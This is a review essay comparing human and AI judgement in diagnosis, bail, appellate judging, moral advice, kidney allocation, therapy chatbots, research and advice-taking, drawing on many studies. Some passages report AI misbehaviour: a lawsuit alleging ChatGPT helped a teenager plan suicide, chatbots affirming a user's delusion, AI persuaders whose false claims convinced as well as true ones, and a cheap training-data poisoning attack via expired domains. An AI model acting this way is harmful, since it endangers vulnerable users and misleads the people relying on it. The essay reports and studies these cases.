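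This is better evidence than the published cases because nobody had selected or tidied the records to make a good puzzle. Most of the researchers worked at universities and hospitals, although one was chief scientist at Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI. The sample was small and came from a single hospital. Like the MYCIN study, the study didn't test judgement at the bedside, where a doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating even if the nurse didn't record it.

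These three studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, and later models would probably do better. The studies are good evidence that a language model can match or beat many doctors at naming a disease from a written description. None of them measured whether patients recovered sooner, which also depends on treatment and on whether patients follow the advice.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

All these comparisons need a known answer, but the decision under study often determines whether anyone learns it. Burgess could count violations only among men the parole board had released. In many of the blood clot studies that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, the doctor's judgement or the rule's result affected which further tests a patient had.

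Bail is the most studied example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting whether he will return to court. If she releases him, the record eventually shows whether he returned, but nobody can observe what he would have done if she had jailed him instead. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, because only some cases get a label, meaning a recorded outcome.

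Suppose judges release 800 of 1,000 defendants and jail the other 200. A program would also jail 200, but 100 of them would be people the judges released. The records show that 40 of those 100 missed their court dates, which jailing them would have prevented. The program would also release 100 people whom the judges jailed, and there is no record of how they would have behaved if released.

If 15 of them would have missed court, the program would reduce missed hearings by 25, but if 50 would have, it would increase them by 10. The higher number is quite possible, because a judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a remark in court that he had no intention of coming back. The existing records would be the same in both cases. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show whether the jailed defendants would have missed court.

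A bank's records have the same gap, but the bank could fill it by lending to a few hundred randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants as an experiment. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial solution in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using several hundred thousand New York City cases. Courts there assigned cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

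Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of another 100. The program goes through the lenient judge's 90 and picks ten more to jail. Because she released all 90, the researchers know what each of them did and don't have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. If 18 of the 90 missed court and the program's ten include 6 of those, then 12 of the 80 people still free missed court. If 15 of the strict judge's 80 missed court, the program chose better than he did, with the same number jailed.

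Kleinberg and colleagues found that their program chose better than the stricter judges in this kind of comparison. Judges had also released nearly half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released missed court. But the method can only show the effect of making a lenient judge stricter, not what would happen if a program released people whom even lenient judges jail.

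To estimate the full effect of replacing the judges' decisions, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. Under that assumption, the program could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more missed court dates. The researchers also tested how far the assumption could be wrong before these gains disappeared, and the program still did better than the judges under fairly pessimistic versions. This is good evidence that the program predicted missed court dates better than the judges did, though the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

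However, a judge who released a high-risk defendant may have expected him to miss court and still thought it worse to jail him, because he would lose his job and leave two children without a carer. If he then missed court, anyone counting missed hearings would record her decision as a mistake, even though she had expected it.

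## Who judges better when there is no agreed right answer

A court can count missed hearings, but no similar count can settle which of two judges is right about an appeal. Much moral advice, therapy and research also lacks such a measure. These judgements fall under what Moor called fuzzy standards, so anyone comparing people with machines has to choose a substitute for the right answer. Researchers have used precedent, readers' approval, the majority's choice, symptom scores and specialists' opinions.

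### Judges, students and GPT-4o

The best-known experiment on machine judges repeated an earlier one on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant.

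*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 91 students from elite American law schools decided the same case. Precedent strongly affected their decisions and the defendant's character did not, which was the reverse of the judges' results.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of both groups. Like the students, it followed precedent and disregarded sympathy. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

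The follow-up used a road accident case in which the court must decide which state's law applies. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide this case and found at best weak evidence that the law influenced them. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the language models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. A "mistake" here meant any departure from the law, although a judge who departs from a surface reading of a flexible legal standard may be using the discretion it gives her.

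The evidence about human judges is more mixed than the comparison suggests. The war crimes experiment had only about eight judges in each version of the case, and Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy in their own experiment. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries and barely detected an effect of precedent. So there is fairly good evidence that precedent affects judges less than lawyers expect, at least in experiments, but it is much less certain that sympathy influences them instead.

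### Whether following precedent is better judging

Posner and Saran argued that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge. Human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. GPT-4o's decisions resembled a student's, and hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than professionals.

The comparison with students is weak evidence. Judges may be better than students at managing a trial or recognising an evasive witness, and the experiment tested neither. It also varied characteristics of the defendant that were supposed to be irrelevant to the appeal. An offender's remorse may be a good reason for a shorter sentence, but a likeable personality has no bearing on whether a lower court misread the law. If the judges had thought otherwise, they could have said so in their written reasons, but these discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's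 characteristics.

Those omissions also weaken another of Posner's objections to AI judges, that the reasons a language model gives may not be the real reasons for its decision. The same seems to have been true of the federal judges. Posner suggested that published opinions give an "official story" of how courts decide, and that models learn from this story without access to how judges actually decide. This might explain GPT-4o's formalism. If judges never write that they liked a defendant, a model trained on their opinions is unlikely to learn to treat likeability as relevant.

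Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, described another way of dealing with bad rules in a conversation with a law professor (Norton and Rapoport, 2025). If the law and the evidence compel her to create a bad precedent, she said, "I will hold my nose and do it". She may then explain in a footnote that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. This resembles what Judge Cassell did in the Angelos case. An experiment that records only who wins the appeal would give her the same score as a judge who saw nothing wrong with the rule. A fairer test of a model would include some rules that produce plainly unjust results, and check both whether the model applied them and whether it pointed out the injustice.

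*JusticeAxis* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It scores models by whether their judgments fall nearest to a reference judgment, to one that applies the rules too rigidly, or to one that uses discretion without a legal basis. These are some of the results:

| System | Nearest the reference | Too rigid | Discretion without a legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
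| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with legal search | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Without legal search, the small Qwen model strayed from the law without justification far more often than it followed the law too closely. When it could look up the law, it almost stopped straying but became slightly more rigid. The two commercial models avoided both faults in most cases, so GPT-4o's formalism may not be permanent. But the benchmark measures agreement with its own reference judgments, and a judge who disagreed with those would rank the models differently.

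### Juries and reasonable people

Courts often ask what a reasonable person would do, so the opinions of ordinary people are an obvious standard here. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 language models 25 questions, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take and how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model estimated the reasonable amount 20 times for each question.

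The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied less, and some models treated a flexible standard almost as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour the government and companies, and their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues regard these patterns as suggestive and want more research. If further research confirms them, a model could agree well with people on average but less well with the people police stop most often.

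"Agreement with people" also depends on which people one asks. GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal like a law student, but *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that most of the eight models it tested answered a question about contracts more like laypeople than legal professionals. Like laypeople, these models predicted that courts would enforce terms that a customer had not truly agreed to. A company might want to know what laypeople expect before writing a contract, but a judge who adopted the models' answer could get the law wrong.

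The lack of variety matters most for juries. Suppose 30 per cent of people think a 40-minute traffic stop is unreasonable. A randomly chosen jury of 12 has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹²) of including at least one of them, so the other jurors will almost certainly hear the objection. If a model gives the majority's answer every time, 12 copies of it will never raise the objection. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement between people than between models from different families, so mixing several companies' models might not help much.

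### An AI arbitrator

Arbitration was an easier place to begin than the courts because the parties can agree in advance on who will settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents without a hearing. The system summarises each side's claims, and the parties check the summaries for accuracy. It then analyses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

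Following rules strictly is more attractive in commercial arbitration than in a war crimes case. Two builders arguing over an unpaid invoice usually want a quick, cheap answer that follows their contract. They also depend heavily on the human arbitrator, since American courts rarely overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong.

Courts have moved more cautiously. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI* (2026) reports that 61.6 per cent of the 112 US federal judges who answered a survey used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5.4 per cent used one daily. Fewer than a quarter of the judges approached replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

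Consistency can also be a weakness if everyone relies on the same system. One panellist in a discussion reported in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* cited research by Google computer scientists showing that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains that the data draws on. An error like this might affect every case in which the fact came up, whereas a corrupt or misinformed judge affects only her own cases unless other courts follow her.

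### Advice that people approve of

Some studies of moral advice ask readers which answer they prefer. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-4o write advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Nine hundred Americans rated GPT-4o's answers as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

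This is good evidence that a language model can write moral advice that people respect, but weaker evidence that the advice is good. The raters were not living with the dilemmas, and nobody followed up with the people who were. Developers also use human ratings to train these models to produce answers that raters like. Appiah was writing for a newspaper and may sometimes have wanted to unsettle his readers.

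In an earlier study, *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for this and sometimes against. The researchers then showed one of the answers to each of several hundred Americans, whose judgements shifted towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but there is still good reason to test newer systems by asking the same question more than once, because a reader who sees a single well-written answer cannot tell whether the system would argue the opposite if asked again.

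### Who gets the kidney

Another approach is to compare a model's choices with those of many people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026, first released in 2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked nine language models to choose between two patients who both needed the only available kidney. The cases came from earlier experiments on people, and the patients differed in features such as age, how much they drank and how many family members depended on them.

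When one patient was better placed in every respect, almost everyone agreed, and the models made the same choice. The models also usually agreed with the majority when the patients differed only in age or drinking. The models disagreed with the majority more often about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents.

The larger differences appeared when considerations conflicted. In one experiment, 289 people compared eight kinds of patient. They generally gave age more weight than drinking, but some favoured an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In more controversial cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long each patient had waited.

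The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17 per cent of people's choices went against the majority. Each model answered the same questions 60 times and departed from its own usual answer between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option, people chose it fairly often and the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference.

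Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on choices by 132 people. Each person had judged 40 pairs of patients, and the models learned from 30 pairs and tried to predict the person's choices on the other 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 per cent correct when people had to choose a patient, and from 45 to 66 per cent when they could also flip a coin. After training, the models did choose the coin flip, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped.

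Disagreement among people limits how well any program can predict their choices from the description of the patients alone. If 80 out of 100 people would choose Patient A, a program that knows nothing else about the person choosing can be right at most 80 per cent of the time. The researchers took the remaining errors as a sign that the models could not learn people's more nuanced preferences, which may be partly right. But a simple decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, did about as well as the best language model. This suggests that there was little more to learn from the three facts about each patient, unless a program could also learn how individuals differ.

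It is also debatable whether a machine should imitate human indecision. A hospital with one kidney must give it to somebody, and patients could reasonably object if the choice changed each time someone asked. The United States avoids this by offering most kidneys from dead donors according to published rules, based on waiting time, tissue matching and other factors. Those rules are as predictable as DeepSeek's preference for youth, but doctors and patients can read them and campaign to change them.

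Indecision is more useful in advice. If a doctor asks a model to choose between two patients and gets the same confident answer every time, she may not realise that a sizeable minority of people would choose the other one. Posner made a related point about courts in the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School. When a case could go either way, he would rather have a person than a language model flip the coin, "so we can argue about it".

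### Symptom scores in therapy

Therapy has better measures of success than moral advice does. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested a chatbot called Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). Their 210 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned each participant to either four weeks of access to Therabot or a waiting list.

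The researchers measured depression with a standard questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, that asks how often over two weeks a person has had problems such as poor sleep or little interest in doing things. After four weeks, the average score had fallen by 6.1 points among depressed participants given Therabot and by 2.6 among those on the waiting list. Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot. Users spent more than six hours with it on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

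The difference of 3.5 points is the best estimate of what access to Therabot added. It may be somewhat too high, because everyone knew which group they were in and people on a waiting list may put off trying other ways to get better. No group saw a therapist, so the trial cannot show whether Therabot works as well as one. Lilia Spytska (2025) compared a different chatbot with therapists in a smaller trial of 104 women with anxiety disorders in war zones. Anxiety scores fell by 30 to 35 per cent with the chatbot and by 45 to 50 per cent with the therapists, who saw each patient three times a week. Few health services could offer that much therapy, so the chatbot's result is still encouraging.

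Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and stepped in another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, including medical advice. The trial therefore tested a specialised chatbot under human supervision, whereas someone who confides in a general chatbot usually has no such protection.

Jared Moore and colleagues tested general and commercial chatbots against guidelines for good therapy in *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (2025). In one message, a user said he knew he was actually dead, and some chatbots went along with this or failed to tell him he was alive. The language models responded appropriately less than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a group of human therapists.

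Some reported harms are much worse. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, but it had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Neither a lawsuit nor a trial the size of Therabot's can show how common such cases are. Even if none of 106 users had come to serious harm, the true risk could be nearly 3 per cent, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number of users. A risk a thousand times smaller would still matter for a product with millions of users.

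Symptom scores show whether machine therapy helps, which was McCarthy's question, at least over a few weeks. They reveal little about whether patients come to see themselves as objects, as Weizenbaum feared. The depression questionnaire includes an item about feeling like a failure, but someone could score well on it and still have come to think of her grief as a fault that software had fixed. Users' high ratings of their bond with Therabot don't resolve Weizenbaum's concern either, since he regarded such attachment to ELIZA as a mistake. A more direct test would compare how patients treated by a chatbot and patients treated by a therapist see themselves a year later.

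One large experiment measured more than symptoms, although it studied ordinary ChatGPT use rather than therapy. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

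### Research and the opinion of specialists

When a research question has no agreed right answer, other researchers usually judge the work. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

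Writing and running code has fairly clear standards, since a program that crashes has plainly failed, but there are no such standards for deciding which experiments would answer an open question or how much their results show. The study suggests that agents in mid-2026 were much better at the engineering than at this kind of judgement. The original authors had worked on the same question, so they were well placed to notice a superficial answer, but they may also have favoured their own approach.

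Two rejections are also hard to interpret without knowing how often people's work gets the same verdict. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so it would reject both of two ordinary papers about 56 per cent of the time. In 2021 the organisers sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about 23 per cent of them. About half the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. These rates may not apply to the original authors, who were not a conference committee. A stronger study would have them judge agents' and people's work on the same questions without knowing which was which.

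Specialists' opinions of an idea can also change once someone carries it out. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2024 that experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a model's idea or a person's, which took each researcher more than 100 hours. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared.

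### Choosing a standard

Some of the standards in these studies conflict mathematically. Suppose a share q of people would give the kidney to Patient A and the rest would give it to Patient B. If most people prefer A, a program that always chooses A agrees with a randomly selected person with probability q. A program that reproduces the variety of human opinion chooses A only with probability q, so it agrees with a randomly selected person with probability:

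q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 0.8, the program that always chooses A agrees with people 80 per cent of the time and always gives the same answer. The program that varies its choices agrees with them only 68 per cent of the time, and if someone asks it the same question twice, it gives different answers 32 per cent of the time. A developer who wants the model's choices to reflect human disagreement therefore has to accept less consistency and less agreement with the majority.

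An adviser can avoid this conflict by describing the disagreement. It could tell every doctor that about 80 per cent of people would choose Patient A, and that the rest mostly give priority to Patient B's children. That answer is consistent and still conveys the range of opinion. A system that allocates the kidney itself cannot do this, because it has to choose one patient.

Readers' approval differs from both agreement with the majority and consistency, because it depends partly on how an answer is written. A program could agree with the majority every time but explain itself so badly that nobody trusted it. It could also contradict itself from one day to the next and still impress each reader.

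Which standard matters most depends on what people want from the judgement. Two builders with a contract may care mainly about predictability, while a patient in therapy may care whether she feels better and can manage without the chatbot. People will also disagree about which standard to use, so whoever chooses it has already made part of the judgement, much as a bank manager does by setting a cut-off. A company that chooses the standard after seeing the results can advertise high approval ratings for a program that gave contradictory advice. Announcing the standard before the test would prevent that and give the people affected a chance to object.

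## Whether a recommendation leaves the decision with the person

Having machines advise and people decide works only if people still decide after hearing the advice, and sometimes they hardly do. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each after a computer flagged it. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the doctors had the authority to decide but can't have read the files, so the computer's flag in effect settled the claims. Most cases are harder to classify, because someone who agrees with a program may have thought carefully and reached the same conclusion.

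### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

People with automation bias follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The opposite mistake, which psychologists often call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is right. Reducing one can easily increase the other. If a hospital warns its doctors to distrust a program, they may catch more of the program's errors but also ignore more of its good advice.

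Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave measured both in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. A typical one asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if 5 machines make 5 parts in 5 minutes. The correct answer is 5 minutes. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first of three experiments, people who consulted it followed about 93 per cent of its correct answers and about 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

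Some of them would have given the tempting answer anyway, so it is fairer to compare them with people who had no chatbot. Those with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

Professionals working in their own field can also give a recommendation too little weight. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues studied radiologists reading chest X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An AI system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions and treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image.

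### When a person and a program do better together

Suppose a doctor is right about 80 per cent of patients and a program about 90 per cent. The question is whether each patient has a certain disease, so if they disagree, one of them must be right. If their mistakes are unrelated, 100 patients divide up like this:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

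The doctor can improve on the program only by overruling it for the 8 patients in the top right. She will do worse if she overrules it for the 18 in the bottom left. Let a be the share of the 8 for whom she overrules it, and b the share of the 18. The number of correct diagnoses is then:

90 + 8a − 18b

Suppose a doctor is right about 80 of 100 patients, a program is right about 90, and their mistakes are independent. On average, the program will be right and the doctor wrong about 18 patients, and the reverse will be true for 8. If she can't tell who is right and overrules the program in half of these disagreements, the pair gets 85 patients right, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the program alone. If she overrules it for 6 of the 8 patients it gets wrong and only 3 of the 18 it gets right, they get 93. To beat the program, she has to be more than 2.25 times as likely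 to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. Automation bias makes her overrule fewer of its mistakes, and algorithm aversion makes her overrule more of its correct answers. If she and the program find the same patients difficult, there are also fewer than 8 mistakes for her to catch.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for this pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small margin of about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination usually improved on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. This fits the example, since someone who is better at a task than the program is probably also better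 at noticing its mistakes.

Combinations of people and AI did worst on tasks that required a decision. They seemed to do better when creating something, such as a piece of writing, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance. All the experiments were published by the middle of 2023, so few involved modern chatbots.

Later work shows that the person can also make the advice worse. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave written medical scenarios to about 1,300 people in Britain. When the researchers entered the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who discussed the scenarios with the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, and did no better than people who used whatever sources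 they liked. Some chatbot users left out important symptoms, and some did not use a correct suggestion. A chatbot's accuracy depends partly on what the user tells it, unlike that of the program in the worked example, which is fixed at 90 per cent.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested advice to a judge in real cases. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment rates how likely the defendant is to miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or sex, and a separate formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial by Kosuke Imai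 and colleagues, the judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. Court staff numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge saw the score in essentially a random half of them. The trial lasted 30 months, between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Their counts show how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation:

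| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |
| Judge was more lenient | 195 (21%) | 162 (17%) |
| Judge was stricter | 89 (9%) | 70 (7%) |

The judge reached the same answer as the program in 70 per cent of cases without seeing its recommendation, so the advice raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the judge was still deciding. An auditor who saw only the right-hand column might conclude instead that the program was making three-quarters of the decisions. A high rate of agreement doesn't show automation bias unless someone knows what the person would have done alone.

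To find out whether the advice improved the decisions, the researchers had to deal with the selective labels problem, since nobody knows how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment provides a way around this. Let M be the number of defendants released on a signature bond who missed court, and W the number released who came back. Let G be the number in the whole group who would have come back if released. The judge's mistakes are then:

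M + (G − W)

The part in brackets counts the defendants who got cash bail needlessly. Nobody knows G, but random assignment makes it about the same in equally large groups with and without the score. G therefore cancels out when we subtract one group's mistakes from the other's, and the difference depends only on the defendants the judge released.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score had no significant effect on the judge's accuracy. They also estimated that if the court had simply followed the recommendations, it would have imposed needless cash bail more often, especially on defendants who were not white. A language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

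How much this matters depends on how bad each mistake is. When the researchers counted missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the score if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. When they counted new violent crimes, the judge was clearly better even if needless bail was only 0.35 times as bad. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score was clearly better.

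The results come from interim data and seem to conflict with the New York study in which a program predicted missed court dates better than judges did. But the New York program used far more information about each case. The Wisconsin recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions, so part of the problem may be the cut-offs someone chose for turning risks into advice. The best policy the researchers found was to show the judge the score only for defendants with many risk factors, and even this would have helped only a little.

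### Clinicians and a language model in Nairobi

Advice from a language model had better results at Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda had earlier used decision trees to display reminders about common conditions, but according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), these rules were too limited for the variety of patients its clinicians saw. Penda's next system, AI Consult, ran in the background while a clinician filled in the patient's record. It displayed green if it found no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to look at red warnings but could disregard them.

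The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found that clinicians with the system made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Clinicians with the system also triggered fewer red warnings as the study went on, which suggests that they were learning from the system.

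The study did not find a significant difference in how many patients later said they felt better. The doctors judged errors from the written records, so a program that prompts clinicians to write fuller records could make their care look better than it was. OpenAI, whose model the system used, helped run the study. Still, its size and use of real patients make the study stronger evidence than most experiments with written cases.

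AI Consult may have worked partly because it showed a warning only when it found a problem. By then the clinician had examined the patient and written down a plan, so the warning gave her a reason to reconsider her own judgement. Penda also had to persuade clinicians to use the tool, and its benefits appeared only after managers encouraged staff to respond to it. An earlier language model tool had needed changes so that it would interrupt at important moments without tiring people with warnings.

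### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor who relies on a program for years may become less able to tell when it is wrong. Recht warns that practitioners with too many mechanical rules to follow can lose expertise, because they spend too much time deferring to their apps, and can become complacent, because following rules is drudgery. Suppose the accuracy of the doctor in the worked example falls from 80 to 70 per cent. She is then right about only 7 of the 10 patients the program gets wrong, and wrong about 27 of the 90 it gets right. To beat the program, she now has to be almost four times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right.

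The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced a program to highlight possible growths on the screen. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the program. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

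A fall of 6 percentage points in a few months would be alarming if the program caused it, but something else may have, because the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the program. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, which may have left doctors more tired or brought in patients with fewer growths. Even with the program's help, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Such programs usually raise detection, so this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed.

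All 19 doctors in the colonoscopy study were very experienced, so it can't show what happens to trainees who have never worked without help. The Nairobi clinicians seem to have learned from their program, perhaps because they saw its advice only after giving their own opinion. The colonoscopy program highlighted growths while the doctors were still looking, so they had less need to find the growths themselves.

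### Advisers that out-argue people

Language models can also argue for their advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled people persuade others. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000.

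Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI system each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

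The AI's advantage apparently came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Whether participants thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

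This is worrying for anyone who has to judge a program's advice by its stated reasons. A loan officer who takes a minute to check each claim would need 12 minutes for the shorter conversation and 37 for the longer one. If she had only ten minutes, she would have to accept most of the longer conversation's claims without checking them. Knowing the subject probably helps, but maybe not enough, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the topic and still 5.4 among those who knew more.

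However, the researchers had told the AI to persuade people, whereas a good adviser should also present the case against its own recommendation. The participants were paid volunteers discussing politics, not professionals deciding a case. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline may matter little for a loan or an operation, where the effect only has to last until the person signs.

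### When a credit score is the decision

Courts have had to settle who makes a decision when a person almost always follows a computer's score. A lender refused a loan to a woman the courts call OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method but kept the details secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

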